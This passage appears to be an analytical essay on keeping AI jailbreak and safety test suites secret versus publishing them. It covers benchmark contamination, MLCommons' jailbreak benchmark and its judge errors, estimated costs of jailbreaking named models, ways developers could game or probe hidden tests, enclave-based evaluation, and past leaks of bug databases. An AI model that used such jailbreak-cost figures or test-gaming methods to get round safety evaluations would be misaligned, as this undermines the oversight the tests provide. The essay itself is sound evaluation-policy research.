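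Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel of experts might have needed weeks to decide. The exception would work better if it took effect automatically, for example when a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of illness, and the panel then had to act to restore the controls. Researchers would get the data immediately, but everyone else would also have access for the first few weeks, including anyone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

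## Can a safety test be trusted if its contents are secret?

Besides keeping information from attackers, people who run safety tests have reason to keep the questions secret from developers. A developer who can see the questions could train a model on them, which would raise its score more than it improved the model.

Suppose a team publishes 100 prompts designed to get a chatbot to help someone break into a heating controller, and the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 20 of them. Its developer trains it to refuse those 100 prompts, and it then passes all of them. On 100 new prompts of the same kind, it still gives 17 unsafe answers. Engineers call it contamination when a model is trained on its test questions. This can also happen by accident, because a public test may end up among the web pages used for training. The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose questions are kept from developers.

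But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes or find out whether they favor one company's models. In *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, Myers describes how researchers at Stanford look for flaws in AI benchmarks. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without access to the questions.

### Do public tests lose their value?

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) rates 26 AI benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading their users. Each of these starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity that the raters chose, and each safeguard reduces one or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference of 0.56 points.

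One of the ratings, called longevity, covers dangers that grow over time, such as developers training on the test. Of the 26 benchmarks, 20 scored 11 or less out of 100. Anthropic's red-teaming conversations from 2022 scored 5. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, while the public version scored 9. AILuminate, a chatbot safety test with secret questions, scored highest, at 75.

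These ratings measure precautions, so they can't show how quickly a public test loses value. A test gets longevity points for secrecy because the raters believed secrecy helps. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how fast models had improved on seven of the benchmarks, and scores on the private puzzles rose more slowly than scores on the others. They considered seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion, and the puzzles may have been harder. Some of the raters had worked on AILuminate, and the ratings rely on what benchmark makers say about their own practices.

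### Practice prompts and official prompts

The AILuminate safety test comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts split at random into two equal sets. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, although only a tenth of it is public and the rest is available on request. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for the published grades.

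Because both sets come from the same pool, comparing a model's results on them can reveal contamination. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.4 percentage points, so the developer has probably trained on the practice set. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve and can use them in the same way to check whether the official set has leaked.

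The judge that scores the answers is secret too. A developer with a copy could run every draft answer through it and send only those that pass. The model would then get a perfect score while still giving any harmful answer that the judge wrongly passes.

insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) said at the launch that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge. The public has to take this claim on trust. Its truth depends partly on whether the three suppliers that wrote most of the prompts honor their contracts, which forbid them to sell the same prompts to anyone else.

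Outsiders cannot easily confirm even which set the open prompts came from. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as a tenth of the practice set, but MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes them as a random tenth of the official test. The second description is probably a mistake, since it would mean that MLCommons had published part of its own secret test, but only someone with the official prompts can be sure.

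Testers can also deal with contamination by replacing the questions. Zhang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation so that a tester can rerun it with new attacks, new models or different random choices and get a fresh test with little human work. Within a batch, every model gets the same prompts, so the results are comparable. To compare results across two batches, the tester has to run some of the same models on both.

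Fresh questions also give less protection if developers know how the tester makes them. The training experiment by Diao and colleagues showed that a model trained on one generator's prompts improves much more against that generator than against others. A developer could therefore use the tester's method to generate practice questions, train a model on them, and do very well on next year's test without making the model much safer against other attacks.

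### What the jailbreak benchmark measured

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, is a good case for weighing secrecy because Maple and colleagues explain in detail what they withheld and why. They tested eight open-weight models, which let MLCommons control what happened to the prompts. Testing a commercial service would have meant sending the prompts to its maker.

Maple and colleagues chose the 264 plain requests from AILuminate's practice set after trying the set on 12 models. They kept requests that at least two models answered unsafely and favored those that most models handled safely. Two people made the final choice. Maple and colleagues then rewrote the requests with twelve known attacks, using the settings that had worked best in trials. They left one attack out of the analysis because of a problem judging its results. The results therefore describe strong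 versions of known attacks on requests that models usually refuse, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

The main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers to attack prompts. With unsafe answers up from 11.08% to 18.65%, the average gap is

88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

This average describes few of the models well. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the average for the five larger ones is

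(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

The gap can also mislead when plain requests have leaked. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests and 20% of attack prompts, a gap of 10 points. Its developer trains it on the practice set, and the rates fall to 2% and 18%. The model is now safer on both, but its gap has grown to 16 points. Readers need to see both rates as well as the gap.

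An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the newer version's lower figure does not show that models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. MLCommons could check whether models have improved by running the old prompts on the new models, but outsiders can't do this without the prompts.

### Could the judge have produced the gap?

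Violent crime had the largest gap of any hazard category, with unsafe answers rising from 1.56% to 16.67%. Eight models answered 24 plain requests each, so 1.56% is three of 192 answers. Three mistakes by the judge could have doubled that rate or reduced it to zero.

In principle, the judge's mistakes could account for the whole average gap. Suppose that 6% of answers are really unsafe whether or not the request is disguised, and that the judge catches 85% of them. If it wrongly flags 6.4% of the safe answers to plain requests but 14.4% of the safe answers to attack prompts, the measured rates are

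plain requests: 0.06 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.064 ≈ 11.1%
attack prompts: 0.06 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.144 ≈ 18.6%

These figures are almost exactly the published ones, although the attacks in this example had no effect. Ineffective attacks are unlikely to explain the published figures, because the attacks used there come mostly from research in which they worked. But Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are much harder to judge than answers to plain requests, and they report only one pair of error rates for the judge. One person labeled most of the answers behind those rates. Anyone with access to the answers could settle the matter by rescoring a sample.

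### What MLCommons released and withheld

| Material | Public | For authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grades and gap; results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all models | The full record for each model |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, their instructions, and how it combines their scores |
| Attacks | A classification of attack types | The attacks used, the finished prompts and the code |
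| Answers | None | All answers, with human labels and scores |

MLCommons therefore withholds some results as well as prompts. The public can see each model's overall result and the eight models' combined result on weapons, but not any single model's result on weapons.

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible, since nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the content has a lawful use, how capable likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials.

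Judging a result by its typical harm would be a mistake for weapons, because nearly all readers do nothing with it and the danger comes from a very few. But a rule that considers only the worst case can justify withholding almost anything about weapons, since it ignores the benefits of publication and how much the information would help an attacker. An attacker could use each model's weapons score to decide which of eight free models to try first, but the score would not reveal an attack. A company choosing a model for its customers might find the same score very useful.

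Maple and colleagues gave child sexual exploitation as much scrutiny as weapons because the content has no lawful use. But child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so they expect to publish those results in future. For weapons, they expect to keep releasing nothing more detailed than the average over all models.

A better reason for holding back the detailed results for now is that version 1.0 can't provide adequate margins of error. MLCommons adopted a member organization's proposal to publish sensitive results for individual models only with these margins. Each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard, so a single answer changes its rate by more than four points. The judge also gives only a yes or no, which makes its uncertainty hard to include. A wrong figure could harm a company's reputation or persuade someone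 to rely on a dangerous model, and a later correction might not reach everyone who saw it.

Publication can't be undone, whereas MLCommons can still publish a withheld result later, so there is reason to wait as long as better data are on the way. Maple and colleagues plan a more accurate judge and better human labels for version 1.1. If the margins of error never become available, the same argument would justify keeping the results secret indefinitely.

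FAR.AI made a different choice for commercial models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names four models and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Attackers can use these figures to decide which model to try first, but publishing them also puts pressure on companies to strengthen their safeguards. That pressure helps less with models people have already downloaded, because companies can't update those copies.

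### What outsiders can still check

Other researchers put reproducibility first. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) requires submitters to publish their attack prompts. But developers can train on those prompts, which gradually makes the scores harder to interpret.

MLCommons published enough for outsiders to make some checks. For example, Maple and colleagues count Google's Gemma 4 31B among the larger models, although their smaller class includes models of up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gemma's exact size may be slightly over that limit. The classification matters because Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to plain requests, so moving it to the smaller class would cut that class's average gap between the two from about 21 points to under 16.

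The grading rule is public too. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and Maple and colleagues expect this to offset some of the judge's error. But false alarms do not cancel out in a ratio. Suppose the reference model gives 2% unsafe answers and another model gives 6%. The second model's rate is three times the reference rate, which earns the lowest grade, "Poor." If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers from both models, the measured rates become 11.8% and 15.4%. The ratio falls to 1.3, and the second model's grade rises to "Good."

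Some problems with a safety test can't be found without seeing its attacks. One attack used the model Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested. That may have put it at a disadvantage, since the prompts were partly tailored to it. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the test. They calculated that leaving out the attack would lower the model's unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is its rate with all eleven attacks included. At R = 0.3, that is at most 7 percentage points. They say the model's grade would stay the same.

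The calculation leaves out a second effect. The same model had also helped Maple and colleagues choose the settings for the attacks in general. They disclosed both facts, which is a good sign, but a reader who doesn't know which attacks they used could not have discovered the overlap and can't look for others like it.

### Who reviews the secret part?

MLCommons decides who may see the withheld material, and Maple and colleagues describe those eligible only as authorized auditors and trusted researchers. They argue that a developer's own assurances are not enough, and the same principle should apply to the people who run the test. Maple and colleagues mention one review of the withheld material so far, in which a member organization examined the attack code, but they don't name the organization or say what it found. Such a review could show whether the attacks match the published research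 they came from, but not whether the judge scored the answers correctly.

Members can also have an interest in the outcome. The paper's contributors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone favored them. Still, MLCommons circulated preliminary results to its working group and to outside experts before publication, while promising the models' developers only 14 days' notice. A company that reviews the attack code learns much more than that, and could train its next model on the attacks before version 1.1. MLCommons (2026) also invites people to propose attacks for future versions, which gives a smaller advantage to anyone whose proposal it accepts, because they will know part of the test.

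According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate's sponsors could also choose at the start whether to appear in the public results. MLCommons now offers developers an online practice test that uses the secret judge. The practice score closely predicts the official result, but developers may not publish it under the MLCommons name. If sponsors could see a practice score before deciding whether to appear, those with poor scores would be more likely to stay out, and the published list would make the industry look safer than it is.

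A review would be more convincing if it came from someone who has no model in the test and whom MLCommons did not choose. That reviewer could take 1,000 answers to plain requests and 1,000 to attack prompts, hide which model each came from, and have several people score them again. If the rates were close to the published ones, the gap between the plain and attack rates would have a margin of error of about three points either way, or somewhat more because many answers share the same request. That would be enough to distinguish a gap of 7.57 points from no gap, and the reviewer could publish the result without releasing any prompts.

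## What lies between publishing a test suite and locking it away?

The holder of a dangerous test suite has options between publishing it and keeping it secret. The table lists six options, starting with the one that gives recipients the most.

| Option | What the recipient gets | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Download after accepting terms | A full copy | Anyone who lies on the form |
| Copy after identity checks | A full copy, or the part an applicant needs | Any approved reader |
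| Sharing inside a member group | Whatever other members contribute | Any member that leaks or stops contributing |
| Test run by the holder | Scores, sometimes with examples | The holder, or a developer who sees the prompts |
| Test run in a secure enclave | A signed score | The maker of the hardware, or someone who breaks into it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Assurance that a flaw exists | Nobody, if the mathematics and the software are sound |

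To repair a chatbot, a developer has to read the prompts it failed on, but customers comparing chatbots need those prompts kept away from developers. Many test suite holders will therefore have to offer both copies of the prompts for repair and scores for comparison.

### Downloads behind a form

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, lets owners require people to fill out a form before they can access a dataset. *Gating Group Collections*, the site's guide for organizations, describes a default setting that automatically gives access to anyone who agrees to share their contact details. Owners can instead review each request by hand, and they can withdraw access at any time, though this doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

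*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the site, notes that these forms often require only a username and an email address, and anyone can create both in a minute. In September 2026, *GuidedBench*, a set of harmful prompts for testing chatbots, also required applicants to describe briefly how they planned to use it, but a dishonest applicant can easily invent a harmless purpose.

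A form still does some good because it gives the owner a list of accounts and keeps out the programs that collect web pages for training, so a model is less likely to learn the test by accident. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, make the same point about password-protected folders but warn that copies may exist elsewhere on the web.

Few owners require even a form for access. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. All thirteen were open to everyone at first release, though adding a form would have taken little effort. Five had no explicit license on their main pages.

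### Copies for named readers

A holder can instead check who applicants are before sending them anything. IBBIS does this for the rewritten toxin sequences, and *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on security weaknesses in systems built around language models, sets out a similar plan. Its public materials include the scoring rules, cleaned-up templates and overall results. Peer reviewers may see the full prompts and answers under their journal's confidentiality terms. Security teams at the affected companies and accredited academic or public-interest labs may also request this material if they agree in writing to keep it secret. Access is temporary, and the holder logs it and watermarks the material.

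A time limit on access works better when readers have to return to the holder's server each time than when they can save the files. EBRAINS's *Human Data Gateway*, a system of this kind for brain researchers, checks that a user has logged in and records the user's consent to the terms and the access itself before opening the data. Even then, a reader can copy what is on the screen.

The main burden of this arrangement is the time it takes to review applications. It can also fail if one careless or dishonest reader shares the suite, which is the main danger. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that controls on access to AI models stop working once a model leaks or someone rebuilds it. A test suite is even easier to share than a model, because 5,000 prompts of ordinary length fit in an email attachment.

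### Sharing inside a group

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats to AI models, dangerous capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, listed six member firms in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop test datasets on dual-use biological and cyber prompts.

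This should speed up repairs, because a jailbreak reported to one company can reach five others without the finder filling out five more forms. It doesn't help compare models, because once all six firms have a test, any of them can train on it.

Much of the difficulty of sharing within the Frontier Model Forum is legal. Its members are competitors, and antitrust law limits what they may arrange among themselves, so the Forum had to build legal safeguards as well as secure channels. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

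Sharing is also voluntary. A firm might withhold a jailbreak that embarrasses it, or one that it has fixed but its rivals have not. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out how the agreement is enforced, if at all, because its full text is not public. The February update gives no figures for how much each member has shared. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other leading AI developers.

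The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI run Safety Pool, a library of test scenarios for self-driving vehicles. To address the problem of members who take scenarios without contributing any, the library starts organizations with a public section and requires credits for scenarios in a restricted section. Organizations earn credits by contributing scenarios, which the library scores for validity and uniqueness. They cannot pay with money, Warwick's Siddartha Khastgir told James (2023) in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*. They can also keep their own scenarios in the database without sharing them, according to the Safety Pool Scenario Database's *Introduction* (2021).

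The library is still running. James counted more than 250,000 scenarios and 500 organizations. In July 2026, the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* page listed more than 270,000 scenarios but only "over 150 organisations." The organization figures may differ because membership was counted differently or because one figure is out of date.

Giving credits for new entries would work badly in a jailbreak library. It would reward members for inventing attacks, and anyone with a generator could earn as many credits as they liked. A driving scenario, by contrast, mostly describes traffic, such as a car cutting in on a wet highway, and is of limited use to someone who wants to cause a crash.

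Safety Pool may also have the contamination problem. Warwick expects British regulators to use it when they approve self-driving systems for sale, yet the developers can practice on the same scenarios. Each scenario is a pattern with adjustable values, such as speeds and distances, so a regulator could avoid this problem by choosing new values for the official test.

### Tests run by the holder

If the holder runs the test itself, the developer does not need a copy of the prompts. This is easy with open-weight models, such as those in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, but outsiders have to trust the holder to run the test properly.

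Testing a commercial service can leak the test prompts to its developer. Rajore and colleagues cite a review which found that 42% of the research papers it examined may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, totaling about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. A developer can promise not to train on the prompts but may have trouble distinguishing them from other users' prompts.

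The model's developer and the test's owner can give both to a third party they trust, which runs the test on the model. Government AI institutes are obvious candidates. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test new models. Government testing continued in 2026, when British and US testers both examined Fable 5.

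The British testers were looking for new jailbreaks, not grading models on a fixed list, so it matters less if the developer sees the prompts. The developer has to fix what they reveal. A government that wanted to rank models on a secret list would need either its own copy of each model or a promise from each developer. It would also need to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses.

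### Tests inside sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the staff of the data center should be unable to read what is in it. The developer can put in a model and the tester can put in a test, and neither sees the other's files. Schnabl and colleagues designed the following procedure:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that asks and scores them.
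2. The enclave starts up with published software and creates two keys. The public key locks files, and the private key, which never leaves the enclave, unlocks them. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software.
3. The developer and the tester check this statement. Each then locks their own files and sends them in.
4. The enclave unlocks the files, runs the test and produces one overall result.
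5. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the result to fingerprints of that exact model and test, and the enclave posts it in a public log.
6. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which can prove to them that its fingerprint matches.

The fingerprints are hashes, like those on Anthropic's ledger of unpublished flaws. The last step stops a developer from submitting a cautious model for testing and selling a different one.

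Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The enclave had no graphics processor, so the team had to compress the model. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the graphics processor, or about 48 times as much.

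Cost would rarely be an obstacle. Running 5,000 prompts in the enclave would cost about $145 if each prompt and its answer totaled 500 tokens. But it would take nearly 16 days, compared with less than three and a half hours on the graphics processor. Compression also changes what the tester measures. The compressed model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, while the full model got 58.9%. The two produced toxic answers at about the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%.

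Newer hardware removes most of the delay. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India used graphics processors with a secure mode. Llama 2 7B took 0.0530 seconds per item normally and 0.0535 seconds in the enclave, a difference of about three seconds over their test set of 5,153 items. They timed only ten inputs of 100 tokens each, and a jailbreak test needs long answers, so a real run would take longer with or without the enclave. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still expected an overhead of about five times with such processors, and noted that a secure session could not span several of them, which would rule out the largest models.

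Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. Running the test on two makers' hardware would make results harder to fake, but it would also give an attacker two places to steal the prompts from.

People who don't want to trust a chip can use cryptography instead. The developer and the tester keep their files on their own machines, which exchange scrambled messages to compute the result jointly. Rajore and colleagues also tried this, and it took 12.3 seconds per item. Running all 5,153 items would take about 17.6 hours, and the machines would exchange roughly 199,000 gigabytes of data.

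None of this shows that the secret questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check, in which an auditor picks 100 questions at random and reads them. If fewer than 95% of the questions in the whole set were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is less than

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

Before the auditor says which questions it wants, the holder publishes a hash commitment to every question, so it cannot swap in better ones later. The enclave can then confirm that the official test used the same questions.

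### Proving a flaw without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Suppose Ann wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls differ in color. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know what color either ball is.

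Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool, described in *Cheesecloth*, that does this for software flaws. The researcher and a skeptic first agree on the exact version of the program and the kind of error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task. The tool turns the program into a huge set of equations that have a solution only if some input triggers that error. The researcher uses her secret input to find the solution. Her computer and the skeptic's then exchange messages that let him check the solution without seeing it.

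The team tested the tool on three old flaws that were already public and fixed.

| Program | Steps the program ran | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 0.8 GB |
| FFmpeg, video software | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption library | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These times come from a machine with 128 processor cores. The OpenSSL run had 260 times as many steps as the GRIT run but took about 600 times as long. Much larger programs may therefore be out of reach without further improvements. The tool also needs the program's source code, or something close to it, which outside researchers often lack. FFmpeg required some manual preparation.

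The proofs do show the skeptic the kind of error and roughly how long the program runs before it happens. For OpenSSL, the team also had to mark which data should stay private and where data leaves the program, so the skeptic could see that passwords might leak over the network. He would not learn which part of the code was at fault.

Such a proof would have been useful in the 1990s, when companies dismissed unpublished flaws as "theoretical." The tool proves that an error occurs but not how much damage someone could do with it, so it would help less in a case like PHP's, where the developers knew about the memory error but not that an attacker could use it to take over a server. Announcing the proof also shows attackers which program to search, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that even a rough hint may now reveal too much. The researcher could avoid this by running the proof privately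 with a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which could then vouch for her.

This method is poorly suited to jailbreaks, because any mistakes by the judge that decides which answers are harmful would carry over into the proof. Schnabl and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge checks of AI models as orders of magnitude slower than checks run in enclaves.

### One test suite, three recipients

Suppose a nonprofit holds 5,000 jailbreak prompts. A large developer wants a grade for its commercial model, a university group wants to make small open models safer, and a regulator wants to know whether the grade is believable. The nonprofit sets aside 500 prompts at random for study and keeps the other 4,500 for grading.

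After an identity check, the nonprofit gives the university group the 500 prompts but not the more dangerous record of which models failed on each one. The group needs to read the prompts because a score alone would show how often its model failed but almost nothing about why.

The developer gets its model tested in the enclave on the 4,500 prompts. If the model gives 360 unsafe answers, its unsafe-answer rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The developer can use that rate to compare its model with others but not to work out what to repair, so it may also ask for the 500 study prompts.

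A developer can use scores to learn about the hidden prompts. It could submit a model rigged to fail only on prompts that mention boilers, and the score would reveal how many prompts do. Twenty such models would reveal twenty such facts. The enclave would hide the rigging from the nonprofit. An exact count out of 4,500 can convey about as much information as 12 yes-or-no answers, and rounding to the nearest whole percent cuts that to fewer than 7. The nonprofit should round the scores and limit the number of runs. The public log lets everyone see how often a developer has tried.

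If the model is too big for an enclave, the nonprofit can send 500 prompts through the developer's own service each round and then retire them. The 4,500 prompts would last nine rounds, but the margin of error in each round would grow to about 2.4 points.

The regulator gets the signed result and a spot check of 100 prompts. The result shows only that a particular model got 8% on a particular test, so the regulator needs the spot check to tell whether the prompts were serious attacks or nonsense.

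### Who decides, and who leaked it?

The holder usually decides who may have a copy, even when an applicant wants to check the holder's own work. An outside panel would be fairer, but it would cost more and increase the number of people who could leak the material.

Most holders that vet requesters look at identity, employer and purpose. An employer is useful mainly because it can discipline someone who breaks the rules. But a university's accreditation doesn't show that its labs can keep files secure, and many people who find jailbreaks don't belong to an institution. A holder could ask them for other evidence, such as flaws they have reported responsibly. It could also judge the request as well as the person, for example by sending only 50 prompts to someone who needs 50.

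Appeals matter because attackers are rare among applicants. Suppose 2 of 1,000 applicants are attackers, and reviewers catch 80% of attackers but wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants. Reviewers would turn away about 50 honest people and one or two attackers, so nearly everyone who appealed would deserve a second look. IBBIS gives its reasons and invites a reply. On Hugging Face, once an owner manually rejects a user, that user cannot request access again, so an applicant who left out an important detail has to find another way to reach the owner.

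Access logs record who had the material but not who leaked it. To trace a leak, the holder can give each recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose 40 groups receive the 500 study prompts, and each prompt has two harmless variants, such as one with "begin" and one with "start." Each group gets its own random mixture of variants. If 20 prompts turn up online, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible mixtures, so the leak almost certainly matches only one group's copy. If only three turn up, there are eight, and about six of the 40 copies would match.

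A holder who words each group's copy slightly differently to trace leaks first has to check that the variants of each prompt work equally well, because a small change of wording can make a jailbreak fail. Two groups that compare their copies can find the differences, and anyone who rewrites the prompts before posting them may erase the marks. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked, which may have been stolen from the group that received it.

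## What happens when a closed catalog leaks, and who is shut out?

Several organizations have lost control of catalogs they meant to keep secret. In the known cases, the harm depended mainly on how many entries had no fix when an outsider got them, and on how quickly people installed the fixes that existed. Even when a closed catalog doesn't leak, people without access are worse off because they have to protect themselves without it.

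### Mozilla's private bug reports

Mozilla tracks flaws in Firefox and its other products in a program called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only certain users can read reports of unfixed security flaws. An attacker logged in as one of these users, apparently with a password the user had also used on another website that was breached. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) dates the earliest confirmed access to September 2014 and mentions signs of access a year earlier.

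According to Bugzilla's logs, the attacker read 185 private entries. Of these, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to security, 22 described minor security flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws in the released browser. It fixed seven of the other ten within 36 days of the attacker reading about them, but the last three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days.

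Someone used one of the ten flaws to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla patched that flaw on August 6, 2015. Mozilla believes the attacker learned of it from Bugzilla, which is likely, although someone else could have found it. Mozilla saw no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine, but this is only mildly reassuring because a careful attack may leave no sign.

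Mozilla announced the theft on September 4, eight days after releasing a version of Firefox that fixed every flaw the attacker could have used. It also began requiring two-factor authentication and cut the number of people with access. Two weeks later, Rapid7's *Bugzilla Privileged Bug Disclosure (CVE-2015-4499)* (2015) described a near miss, in which a flaw in Bugzilla itself could have let outsiders read private reports on sites that granted access by email address.

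Prompt repair protected Firefox users from most of the harm this theft could have done, because four in five of the severe flaws had already been fixed when the attacker read about them. The 4,147 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers in November 2026 would be far more valuable to steal.

### A breach that Microsoft did not announce

In early 2013, a skilled hacking group broke into several large technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter, through employees' Macs. Microsoft said that February that the intruders had infected a small number of its computers. *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017) reports, citing five former employees, that the group had also broken into the company's database of unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used software. The former employees said that little more than a password had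 protected the database.

The former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws within months, but whether the leak caused harm is much less certain. Microsoft compared the dates of later attacks on other organizations with the dates when it had recorded flaws in the database and patched them. Attackers had used some of the flaws, but the company concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere.

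Three of the five former employees considered the study inconclusive. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks began, but most sophisticated attacks don't cause crashes, and the most sensitive computers are the least likely to send such reports. The study could therefore have missed the attacks a skilled group would make with stolen flaws. Two current employees told Menn that the company stood by its findings.

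Microsoft declined to discuss the breach with Menn. Two men who were senior cybersecurity officials at the US defense and homeland security departments at the time said they had not known about it. Announcing the theft before the flaws were fixed might have prompted more attacks, but that was no longer a reason for silence once the patches were out. Mozilla's users learned what had happened within days of the last fix. Microsoft did not tell its customers, so they had no chance to check their own systems for break-ins from those months.

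### Government exploits in WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with several other NSA tools. After learning that it might have lost the tool, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

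Defenders had a month to install the patch before the leak, but many did not. The encyclopedia article *The Shadow Brokers* reports that the leaked tools infected over 200,000 systems in the first two weeks. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment, struck on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), and British hospitals were among the victims. NotPetya, another destructive attack, used the same exploit on June 27, 105 days after the patch.

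The NSA's warning made the patch possible, but International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* notes that the agency did not make clear to the public how dangerous the flaw could be. An administrator who saw an ordinary-looking security update in March had no way to know that outsiders already had a working exploit for the flaw it fixed.

Many organizations would still patch too slowly. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems, so they would have been unprotected on day 59. Once a patch exists, a stolen exploit is less valuable than it was in 2017 if a model can build one from the patch in half an hour, because the theft saves attackers less work. A stolen exploit for a flaw that has no patch is as dangerous as it was then.

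### Leaks from companies with early notice

Microsoft gives security companies in its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) advance details of the flaws it is about to patch, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement.

In March 2012, two days after releasing a Windows patch, Microsoft found public code that used the patched flaw to crash computers. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match information given to MAPP members, but said the company knew of no public code that could take over a machine. That May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement. The finding of a breach was Microsoft's own, and the company would not explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the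 firm had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*.

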